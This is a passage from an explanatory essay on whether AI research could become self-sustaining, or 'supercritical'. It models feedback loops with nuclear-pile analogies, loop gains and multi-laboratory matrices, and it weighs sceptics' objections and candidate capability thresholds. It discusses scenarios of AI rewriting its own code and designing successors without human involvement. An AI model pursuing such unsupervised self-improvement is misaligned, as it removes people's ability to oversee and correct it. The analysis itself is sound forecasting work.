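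With a at 0.9, χ at 0.5 and σ at 0.6, the reproduction number is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. If the laboratory then cleared its review and testing queues, raising χ to 0.83, the number would reach 1.25 with no change in the AI itself. Operational closure also differs from autonomy. Burtsev points out that closure can be high in a laboratory where people check everything efficiently, and low in a highly automated one whose results keep failing their tests.

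The reproduction number does not depend on the baseline pace r. A laboratory with twice the money may advance twice as fast, but it then reaches both the harder problems and the better AI sooner by the same factor. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether AI research is supercritical. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research doesn't change the threshold either, but it limits how fast growth can be above the threshold.

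### How the two conditions agree

Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related condition. The two conditions are the same without the delay. To see this, let x be the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, A. Then x rises at the growth rate of A, which is discovery divided by A.

When A rises by 1%, the direct effect of past progress raises discovery by p percent, but dividing by the larger A takes away 1%. The net effect on the growth rate is a fall of 1 − p percent, and that is what Burtsev calls hardening. The route through AI raises the growth rate by q percent, which is the realised feedback, χ × a. So

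σ = 1 − p and χ × a = q

The condition p + q > 1 can be rearranged as q > 1 − p, and dividing by 1 − p gives

q / (1 − p) > 1

This is both Burtsev's reproduction number and the loop gain, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the Jones equation, that rate is β. The total elasticities of 0.85 and 1.15 in the earlier examples correspond to loop gains of 0.75 and 1.25. The two measures differ in value but always cross one together. The division works only if p is below one, because otherwise past progress alone would sustain growth.

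The match also depends on treating two kinds of efficiency as one. Cunningham and colleagues measure the cost of training an AI system, while Burtsev measures the cost of getting research tasks done. A method that made training much cheaper but left AI just as expensive to run would change the two measures by different amounts. The agreement is also little evidence that real AI research has a threshold at one, since both models assume that a single number can sum up progress and that its growth depends smoothly on its level.

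For measurement, Cunningham and colleagues split the loop gain into three factors:

loop gain = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency

The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort in a period of steady growth, the same ratio as in the conventional method. The other two factors depend on the scale used for capability, which has no natural unit. If a new scale doubled every percentage change in capability, the response of capability to efficiency would double and the response of research effort to capability would halve, leaving the product unchanged. (Cunningham and colleagues use the name "loop gain" for the product of these two factors alone.)

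This split assumes that human researchers, AI researchers and computers all contribute to a single pool of research effort, which always faces the same diminishing returns. This assumption is hard to check, but it allows data from decades of mostly human research to predict the results of AI research. If AI systems worked through a different set of ideas, perhaps finding many small optimisations quickly and then getting stuck, the historical returns to research would be a poor guide to the returns to AI research.

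### The multiplier below the threshold

A loop gain below one still matters, because feedback multiplies whatever growth the outside inputs provide. Suppose that more researchers and more computers push discovery up by s percent a year. If efficiency grows by g percent a year, hardening pulls the growth rate down by σ × g percent a year, and feedback pushes it up by χ × a × g percent. Growth is steady when these effects cancel:

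g = s / (σ − χ × a) = (s/σ) × 1/(1 − loop gain)

Here s/σ is the growth that the outside inputs would produce with no feedback. The factor 1/(1 − loop gain) has the same form as the 1/(1 − k) by which a subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from its source, and it comes from the same kind of series. If the outside inputs alone would double efficiency once a year, the results are:

| Loop gain | Multiplier | Time for efficiency to double |
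|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 5 weeks |

At a loop gain of 0.9, ten doublings a year would still depend on outside inputs, though they would look like an explosion to most people. The model multiplies a growth rate, whereas a subcritical pile multiplies a number of neutrons, which stays constant if the source is constant. AI research therefore needs outside inputs that keep growing to maintain a constant growth rate. If a laboratory stopped hiring and buying chips, its algorithms would keep getting slightly better, but its growth rate would gradually fall towards zero.

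The multiplier also takes time to build up. If the loop gain jumped overnight from zero to 0.9, with a hardening of 0.6 and the yearly doubling in the table, progress would take about five years to reach half of its new pace, even with no delay in the loop. The gain would probably have changed again by then, so the table is a better guide to the eventual pace of progress at a given loop gain than to its pace at any moment.

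This multiplier climbs as steeply as the pile's when the loop gain is near one, so small errors in the gain there can greatly change forecasts. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find a similar steepness in a model of the whole economy, where long-run growth doubles when AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector and becomes explosive at 13%. Those percentages are low partly because the model rules out bottlenecks. If the tasks that only people can do held back the rest, adding AI workers would bring less and less benefit. Davidson and colleagues add that growth could still become explosive if AI took over new tasks fast enough to offset this.

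### Several loops and several laboratories

Real AI research has more than one loop. Better AI earns money, which pays for more chips, and several laboratories learn from one another's work. Describing such a system requires a table of loop gains rather than a single one. Suppose two laboratories, North and South, each have a loop gain of 0.7, so that in each round of development, an improvement at either laboratory leads to further improvements there worth 0.7 as much. It also leads to improvements worth 0.4 as much at the other laboratory, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs.

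| Round | North | South | Total | North with no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |

Neither laboratory is supercritical by itself. If North were cut off from South, the effects of its first improvement would shrink by 30% each round. But the total for the pair rises by 10% each round, because each improvement causes 0.7 of another where it was made and 0.4 at the other laboratory. Two subcritical piles can similarly go critical when they are close enough together, because neutrons that leak out of one pile can then enter the other.

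The four numbers form a matrix, with 0.7 in the two entries for feedback within a laboratory and 0.4 in the two entries for transfer between laboratories. Whatever mix of improvements the laboratories start with, it settles into fixed proportions after enough rounds, and the total then grows or shrinks by the same factor each round. That factor, which takes the place of k, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, here 1.1. Burtsev proves that, with delays left out, a group of laboratories is stable when the largest eigenvalue is below one and unstable when it is above one. Each entry in Burtsev's matrix is the feedback from one laboratory to another divided by the hardening that the receiving laboratory faces, so the entries are loop gains too.

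Two laboratories that are each subcritical alone form a supercritical pair when the product of the transfers between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls from one. Each laboratory here falls short by 0.3, so the shortfalls multiply to 0.09. The transfers multiply to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so the pair is supercritical. A follower that copies everything but gives almost nothing back does little to make the pair supercritical. If North's improvements were worth 0.9 at South but South's were worth only 0.05 at North, more would pass between them in total, but the transfers would multiply to just 0.045. The largest eigenvalue would then be about 0.91, and the pair would be subcritical.

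Burtsev's examples use illustrative numbers, and the actual transfers between AI companies are unknown. An estimate of these transfers would have to exclude duplicated work, since a laboratory gains nothing from hearing about a method it has already found.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same algebra to two kinds of research within a single laboratory, one on making AI cheaper to train and the other on making it cheaper to run. When AI is cheaper to run, the laboratory can run more AI researchers to work on training methods. Better training methods produce more capable systems, which can find further ways to cut running costs. This extra loop can push the laboratory past the threshold even if the training loop alone would not.

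*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to the whole economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. Automating a task in computer hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware research.

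In one of the economic loops, more capable AI raises output, part of the output buys computers for training, and the extra training makes AI more capable. This loop doesn't need better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could sustain an acceleration by itself if it were strong enough, and that it can operate within a single company, with the company's revenue in place of national output.

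The loop gain therefore depends on which inputs count as outside the loop. Tadepalli holds the stock of computers fixed, because chips are unlikely to be part of the loop over the short periods in which people expect an explosion. Over a decade, AI revenue could pay for many new chip factories, and those chips would belong inside the loop. The same AI industry could therefore be subcritical over a year but supercritical over ten. The loop gain also depends on which companies the loop includes. In the example, North's managers could correctly measure their own loop gain as 0.7 and still be part of a supercritical pair.

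## The case that the comparison misleads

Models like the one of the two laboratories are based on the assumption that improvements multiply roughly as neutrons do, and are used to calculate the multiplication factor. Critics of the analogy doubt this assumption or think that people draw the wrong lesson from nuclear history.

### The leap in explosives

The abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons is not a reason to expect AI to arrive abruptly. Critical mass may seem to explain the leap in explosive power from TNT to the first atomic bombs. Too small a lump of uranium doesn't explode at all, which might be why nobody built weaker nuclear weapons first.

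Grace argues that critical mass can explain only a tiny part of the leap in explosive power. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if bombs of every size had been possible and had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress, at the old rate, in under seven. Chain reactions weren't new, since chemical explosives also depend on them.

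AI's closest parallel to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy is probably the speed of its hardware. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss how neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. But transistors had this advantage for decades before AI could do much research, and Hanson points out that every competing team has it. Grace's argument therefore removes one reason to expect an abrupt arrival. It does not weaken the comparison with a single pile, which Grace allows may be an important analogy.

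### Fuel, neutrons and fire

A reader of Yudkowsky's later exchange with Christiano objected to using a pile as the analogy. A pile's state depends on the amount of fuel, which sets k, and the number of neutrons, which multiply. Fermi's k was 1.0006 whether the pile held a thousand neutrons or a billion. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence is the only quantity, so it must both multiply and set k. The reader suggested fire as a better analogy, since a fire either has enough heat to keep itself going or goes out.

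In a fire, hot fuel burns faster and burning heats it further, while some of the heat escapes. Below the ignition temperature, heat escapes faster than burning supplies it, so the fuel cools; above that temperature, the fuel keeps getting hotter. Whether a fire starts therefore depends on how much heat is applied at first, and a log that won't light from a match may catch from a blowtorch. In a subcritical pile, by contrast, even an enormous burst of neutrons dies away. Fire also uses up its fuel, much as researchers use up the easy discoveries, whereas Chicago Pile-1 used very little of its uranium.

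But a log that fails to catch cools back to room temperature, while an AI whose self-improvement stalls stays as capable as it has become, because knowledge mostly isn't lost the way heat is. The one-variable models also have no equivalent of an ignition temperature. In the Jones equation with feedback through AI, growth accelerates from any starting level if the total elasticity is above one, and from no starting level if it is below. As long as the elasticity stays constant, such a system never crosses a threshold from subcritical to supercritical.

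The analogy can keep both of the pile's quantities if the neutrons stand for the current rate of improvement and the fuel stands for the state of the research system. That state consists of how capable the AI already is, how many chips the laboratories own, how well they test and deploy what they find, and how many easy ideas remain. If the chain reaction dies out, the rate of improvement falls to zero, but the research system keeps everything it has gained, which solves the problem of the leaking heat. The problem with this mapping is that improvements change the research system, as if each neutron could add a brick to the pile or take one away.

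Suppose, for example, that k starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.002 for every point of capability gained, so that it reaches one at 50 points. The table gives the points gained in each round, with an ordinary pile for comparison.

| Round | k fixed at 0.9, first gain of 10 | k rising, first gain of 2 | k rising, first gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
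| 20 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 52 |

If k is fixed, the gains die out whatever the size of the first one. If k rises, a first gain of 2 points leads to a total of about 28 before the gains stop, but a first gain of 10 takes the total past 50, after which each round adds more than the one before. Whether the same research system stalls or takes off then depends on the size of the first gain, just as whether a log catches fire depends on the size of the flame.

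So the reply keeps the pile's two quantities, but the resulting system behaves like fire. A pile can become critical only through a change to its fuel or their arrangement, whereas AI research might become critical after one lucky discovery or a single burst of spending, if improvements raise k. If improvements lower k instead, because each one leaves harder problems behind, a supercritical system could shut itself down like a fire that runs out of wood. Whether k exceeds one still determines if improvement is growing or shrinking at a given moment, but in AI it is a poor guide to what happens many rounds later.

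### Improvements have no natural unit

Yudkowsky conceded in 2008 that improvements to AI aren't interchangeable as neutrons are. Forethought raises the deeper difficulty that even if everyone agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they might still disagree about how much more, because a ranking doesn't measure the size of the difference.

Chess programs, for example, have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady rate, so researchers sometimes describe their progress as merely linear. But each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the programs' odds against a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, and Forethought finds it unclear which is better.

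The choice of scale can even move a system from one side of the threshold to the other. Here is one imaginary AI, measured in three ways, with all outside inputs fixed:

| Year | Score | Logarithm of the score (base 2) | Logarithm of that logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |

The AI is supercritical by its raw score, because its growth rate rises every year. It is exactly critical by the logarithm, which doubles once a year. It is subcritical by the last measure, which gains one point a year and so has a falling growth rate. Milder changes of scale don't cause this problem. For example, squaring every score doubles every growth rate, so a growth rate that rises on the old scale also rises on the new one.

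If a score kept following the equation for hyperbolic growth, it would reach infinity at a finite date, and even its logarithm would reach infinity on the same date. Forethought calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Whether growth is heading for infinity at a finite date doesn't depend on which similar measure one uses. The length of a round of improvement doesn't depend on the measure either, because it is a number of days.

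Some common measures aren't similar, however. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks. At 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000, and at 100% it never fails. As the percentage rises by that one point, the number of tasks between failures goes to infinity. Forethought compares this to the early mathematics of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

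The same could happen with METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes half the time. An AI with an infinite time horizon could handle the kinds of computer work in the test however long the task, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

The economic models avoid most of this trouble by using quantities that have units. Algorithmic efficiency is calculated from the number of computing operations, and Burtsev's measure from the cost of a fixed set of tasks. On these scales, a loop gain above one has a definite meaning, but it concerns efficiency rather than intelligence. Forethought calls the result a labour explosion, because the computers do the work of ever more researchers who are no cleverer than before. It treats this as something of a lower bound, since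 the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But even unlimited computing might not help much with problems whose answers no program can check, because recent progress has relied heavily on training AI with checkable answers.

### Many loops and many bottlenecks

Hanson's criticism starts from how economies grow. Dozens of factors develop together, and more of one often speeds up the growth of another, yet the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can build a model in which growth goes to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. Hanson writes in the debate with Yudkowsky that a real explosion requires a feedback loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

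For self-improvement to accelerate, feedback has to outweigh diminishing returns. Hanson accepts that condition but doubts that AI will meet it suddenly. Many factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but by Hanson's count only three events raised the overall rate greatly, suddenly and permanently: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and most factors don't have such an effect.

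This argument relies on a track record, which is of limited use for a new mechanism. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the example of a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York. To predict whether it would cause human extinction, one would work out how much energy it released and what that energy did, and the history of economic growth would be little help. But physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands AI research. Without a trusted account of the mechanism, the record of three jumps still counts as evidence, though Hanson agrees it is weak.

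Hanson also satirizes the argument by imagining clever people who discover a deep theory of cities. Each improvement to their ideal city makes the next one more valuable, in a spiral that ends with the planners ruling the world. Nobody fears this, because a city works well only when people get many details right, and Hanson thinks minds are similar. Yudkowsky replied in a live debate in 2011 that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. But he agreed that if Hanson were right, and the causes of intelligence were split into many small pieces developed in many places, there would be no "nuclear-pile-gone-critical effect", because any one pile would do only a small fraction of the world's thinking about AI.

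That rules out a runaway within a single laboratory, but not across the industry. Laboratories that are each subcritical can be supercritical together, and Hanson said in the same debate that growth could become very fast on a world scale. According to a summary of the 2008 exchange, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Neither was estimating whether AI research as a whole has a threshold.

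*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes fifteen of Hanson's arguments against a local intelligence explosion. One is that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may bring little benefit below some threshold and a great deal above it. If so, the human case that Yudkowsky relies on was a chain reaction among many brains rather than within a single improving brain.

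Hanson's assumption that every AI project is small compared with the rest of the field is the part of his case that has held up least well. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) describes two or perhaps three companies pulling ahead, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Each of those companies would be too large a share of the field to treat as negligible.

Christiano's view, that AI will become more useful along fairly smooth trends, is also compatible with a threshold. Suppose k starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 per round, with a round every three months and no outside help. The improvement in each round shrinks to a little over half its original size over two and a half years, until k reaches one, and then takes about as long to recover. On a graph this would be a shallow dip, with no abrupt change when k passes one.

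k would cross the threshold abruptly only if a single discovery raised it far more than earlier ones had. Hanson calls this "a quite unusual lumpiness" compared with the history of innovation, including recent machine learning, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*. Christiano and Hanson both deny that the crossing would be sudden, but their arguments are compatible with there being a threshold.

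### Losses inside the laboratory

Lambert, who works on training language models, comes closer to denying that a runaway is possible. He says a runaway would require models to help build further models, each model to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. He agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to prevent the other two conditions from being met, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

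Some of the friction arises because AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the model with the lowest error isn't always the one people find most useful. Lambert writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls immense excitement about software that would design AI models automatically when he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, but that software never changed his job.

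Adding more agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four at once, but not many people can direct 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. The agents are also so alike that they tend to come up with the same ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design in which the sequential part of a job limits the total speedup, as the human-only tasks do in Tadepalli's model. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, but a hundred finish it only about nine times as fast.

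The last source of friction is that people decide who gets computing power. Agents today use less than $1 million of computing a day for optimisations. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing to run whole experiments by themselves.

But losses alone don't keep a process subcritical. A critical pile loses about 1.4 of the 2.4 neutrons from each fission, and the reaction continues because enough remain to cause the next one. Lambert doesn't estimate how much remains after losses in AI research. His more damaging claim is that losses grow as companies add computing and agents. In that case, k would fall as AI did more of the work, so an acceleration could begin and then die out. There could still be a threshold, but k wouldn't stay above one long enough for an explosion.

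Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress also depends on the scale, as with the chess programs. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) reports an assessment by METR which found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. This early finding counts against linear progress, which would have continued at a constant rate, but not against a subcritical loop, because a loop gain of 0.5 would also eventually double the rate. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments concern the speed and scale of self-improvement, not its direction.

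### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Other bottlenecks lie outside AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's abilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. A slow trial delays the benefits of AI, but it isn't part of the loop in which AI improves AI. It could slow that loop indirectly, since companies that earn less from AI can buy fewer chips, but that would take years to matter. AI research could therefore be well above the threshold while hospitals changed at their usual speed.

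Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, but they object to the tests that others use. Most of those tests use tasks whose results are easy to check. AI has improved rapidly on these tasks, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. In their own first tests, they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

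This is good evidence that the agents could not yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about the loop gain, because an agent that can't write an acceptable paper may still greatly speed up the work of someone who can.

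## Which ability would push AI past the threshold

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Recursion Magic* asked whether an AI needs a critical mass of intelligence before its self-improvement can run away, as Fermi's pile needed enough uranium, and whether anyone could work out how much. Proposed answers range from skill at programming to mastery of everything a researcher does. An ability counts as the threshold only if it raises the loop gain above one, and an ability could speed up research a lot without doing that.

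### Programming

Early writing on seed AI set the lowest threshold. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that may start with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code without human help until it reasons at least as well as people. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) relies on such a program to improve itself until it can decide for itself what to do next.

The program could start so low because it would have a special talent for code. Yudkowsky's *What is a codic cortex?* (2000) proposes a built-in sense for code, analogous to the visual cortex, that detects small features of a program first and larger ones later. People have no such sense, and in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, Yudkowsky compares human programmers to blind painters who work one pixel at a time. He suggests that an AI with this sense might beat them at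 programming before it matched their general intelligence.

The Foresight article replies that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can automate it without solving the whole problem of AI. Computers are good at the bookkeeping, but the hard part is inventing concepts and understanding the program's subject. The field of automatic programming had already tried to turn written specifications into working code. A veteran of its last project blamed the failure on the need to understand ordinary language, which nobody could program without general AI.

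AI abilities have developed in an order closer to the one Yudkowsky predicted. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems, but was still much worse than people at choosing goals. However, the coding skill came from models trained on language in general, without a special component for code, which is closer to the Foresight article's prediction.

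Another objection is that better code soon stops helping. *Why AI may not foom* points out that a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. The largest gains come from choosing the right general method, and later adjustments help less and less. This limits what an AI can gain from polishing one program, but not from inventing a different one.

Cunningham and colleagues model an intermediate case, in which AI improves only some parts of the training process. Suppose that training a model costs $100 million, half of it for steps that AI can make cheaper and half for steps that it can't. Halving the cost of the AI-assisted steps lowers the total to $75 million, and halving it again lowers the total to $62.5 million, but further halvings can never bring it below $50 million. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other steps.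 They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that Engelbart had the key insights but failed because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. An AI that programmed brilliantly but worked alone on its own code would also lack that community.

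*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that attempts to build a system that learns and improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the bootstrap fallacy. In 2008 Yudkowsky set a higher threshold, expecting the real runaway once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, so that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. He thought this would happen around when AI reached human-level thinking, though a weaker cascade might begin earlier.

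*AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, again treated programming as a trigger. Its "superhuman coder" can do all the coding in AI research at the level of a company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It doesn't need to be good at deciding what to investigate. The forecast estimated that such a coder would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, which would soon lead to an AI that could do the rest of AI research.

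### An AI that writes all the code and chooses no experiments

Suppose a laboratory has a coder of this kind, but people still decide what to test and what the results mean. Before the AI arrived, coding took 70% of the researchers' time and deciding took 30%. At first the AI codes at the pace the staff used to, but each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, the laboratory's computers can run twice as many copies, so coding output doubles. If the return to research is 1.6, as in the earlier example where efficiency tripled while research inputs doubled, the loop gain is 1.6 times the percentage by which 1% more coding raises research effort.

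If the work has to happen in sequence, that percentage falls quickly. A project that used to take 100 days takes 37 once coding is ten times as fast, with seven days of coding and the same 30 days of choosing. Speeding up the coding by another 1% now speeds up the project by only about 0.2%. The loop gain, which began at 1.12, has dropped to 0.30. It fell below one once coding was 1.4 times as fast, when the project still took 80 days and coding took 50 of them.

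The result is different if more coding can make up for a limited ability to choose ideas, because the laboratory can then try many ideas without thinking hard about which to try. The table compares three degrees to which coding can substitute for choosing.

| Amount of coding, compared with the original staff's | Loop gain if coding can't replace choosing | Loop gain if it partly can | Loop gain if it easily can |
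|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 10 times | 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 100 times | 0.04 | 1.12 | 1.53 |

(In the middle case, 1% more coding always adds 0.7% to research effort. The last column assumes an elasticity of substitution of two, so that a 1% fall in the relative cost of coding leads the laboratory to use 2% more of it relative to choosing.)

An equally skilled AI starts a lasting acceleration in one laboratory and a brief spurt in another. The share of research that it speeds up also matters. In the middle column, coding has to make up at least 62.5% of research for the loop gain to reach one, and at 50% the gain would be 0.8. If the return to research were one instead of 1.6, coding alone could not reach the threshold in any column, as long as the human share of the work was above zero. These figures assume that progress only adds copies of the same coder, and the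 loop gain would be higher if the coder also became more skilful.

How far AI coding can replace skill at choosing ideas depends on how much it costs to test each idea. Suppose a good researcher's ideas work one time in ten and random ideas work one time in a hundred. A laboratory with no judgement can then match the researcher by running ten times as many experiments. The AI can write the code for all of them, but the laboratory still has to supply the chips. It can afford to do so for ideas that can be tested on a tiny model within minutes, but the expense would be ruinous for ideas that can be tested only in a full-sized training run.

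Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, meaning a sense of which problems and results matter, the evidence still implies "compounding acceleration", because people can concentrate on the small part of the work that sets the direction. But if 5% of the work stays with people and must happen in sequence, better coding adds almost nothing as the laboratory nears twenty times its old productivity. Anthropic already reports such a bottleneck in code review, where its engineers can't keep up with the code Claude produces.

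Anthropic makes a stronger case that only a small part of research needs taste. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work that suits Claude well. If that is right, the coder's share of research is nearer 95% than 70%, and even a modest ability to do the rest might be enough to pass the threshold.

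### The whole of a researcher's job

Setting the threshold at an AI that can also choose experiments avoids this bottleneck. Good set it higher than his argument required, because only one of his ultraintelligent machine's abilities, designing machines, contributes to the intelligence explosion.

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "crossover" point, beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. Because crossover depends only on who does most of the work, a system can pass it while still subcritical. In the earlier example of a pile with a k of 0.9, fission supplied 900 of the 1,000 neutrons, and it becomes the main supplier once k passes 0.5. Similarly, in the steady-growth formula for AI research, feedback accounts for half of all progress when the loop gain is 0.5. AI could therefore drive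 most of its own improvement while the pace still depended on people adding researchers and chips.

In *AI 2027*, the stage after the coder is a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments. The forecasters expected it to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by about 25. Their later model, published in December 2025, treats coding and research taste as separate stages of automation. They then ask whether improvements in taste alone could make each doubling of capability quicker than the one before. That question has the same form as the loop gain, because taste has to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so automating the job no longer guarantees an explosion.

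Anthropic considers full recursive self-improvement to begin when an AI can design and develop its own successor without people. It expects that the pace would then depend on how much computing power is available, or on how quickly ways are found to use it better. It compares the remaining gap to the stages of a career, in which junior staff carry out tasks specified by others, experienced staff work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems deserve attention.

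Taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off on an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But the human had chosen badly in all of these cases. In another 127 cases, where the human's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

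The line between coding and choosing is less sharp when success has a clear score. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

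The main objection to setting the threshold at the level of a human researcher is that the loop gain need not cross 1 there. Full automation is not always enough to cross the threshold in the Jones equation, and it is not necessary in Tadepalli's model. Matching a human researcher matters because it removes one bottleneck, but whether the loop gain then exceeds 1 depends on the other bottlenecks.

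### Research ability without wider usefulness

An AI that can do AI research doesn't need to be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the feedback loop, so broad capability doesn't appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress.

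Broad capability will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep carrying over to it. In the earlier example, total elasticity is 1.15 and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 11% per doubling. Suppose, however, that each 1% gain in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.3%. The sum is then 1.15 − 0.3, or 0.85. Because this is below one, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 10% with every doubling. AI research would still accelerate inside the laboratory, but the usefulness of its products to hospitals and law firms would grow more and more slowly.

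Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, whereas other practical skills may depend on data that nobody has collected. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably cover work that is easy to check, including AI research, mathematics and much of software, so its effects outside AI research would be noticeable but uneven.

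The clean division between the two is a strong simplification. An AI that only chased benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make AI useful everywhere. But if the next large gain in efficiency needs the kind of vision that benchmarks don't measure, an AI without broad ability won't find it, and the acceleration will be another growth spurt. In either case, economic statistics are a poor guide to whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

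### Introspection

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) put the threshold at introspection, by which they mean an AI's capacity to simulate its own operations well enough to find and fix its faults. They start from von Neumann's critical size, below which automata can build only simpler automata. Von Neumann's self-copying machine avoided this decline by carrying a blueprint of itself, which it both followed and copied.

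Zhang and colleagues base their mathematics on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes, the theorem guarantees that some program behaves exactly like the one the procedure produces from its code. If the procedure is "print this code", some program must print its own code. If it is "run this code for up to a million steps", some program must simulate itself for that long. Zhang and colleagues add a step that scores the simulation and another that rewrites the code in response. The theorem then guarantees a program that tests itself and rewrites itself into a new program that can do the same.

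The paper proves that introspective self-improving programs exist, that they can alter any part of themselves, including the part that makes the alterations, and that no general method can decide whether a given change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this structure is the threshold, meaning that only a system with it can keep modifying itself without human help. They note that even if the conjecture is true, such a system need not get steadily better.

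Self-reference of this kind is also easy. A program that prints itself can fit on one line, so the ability alone can't distinguish a runaway AI from a harmless one. AI research as laboratories practise it doesn't seem to require introspection either. An AI can try a change on a small model and keep it if the scores go up, just as engineers improve models they could never simulate in their heads.

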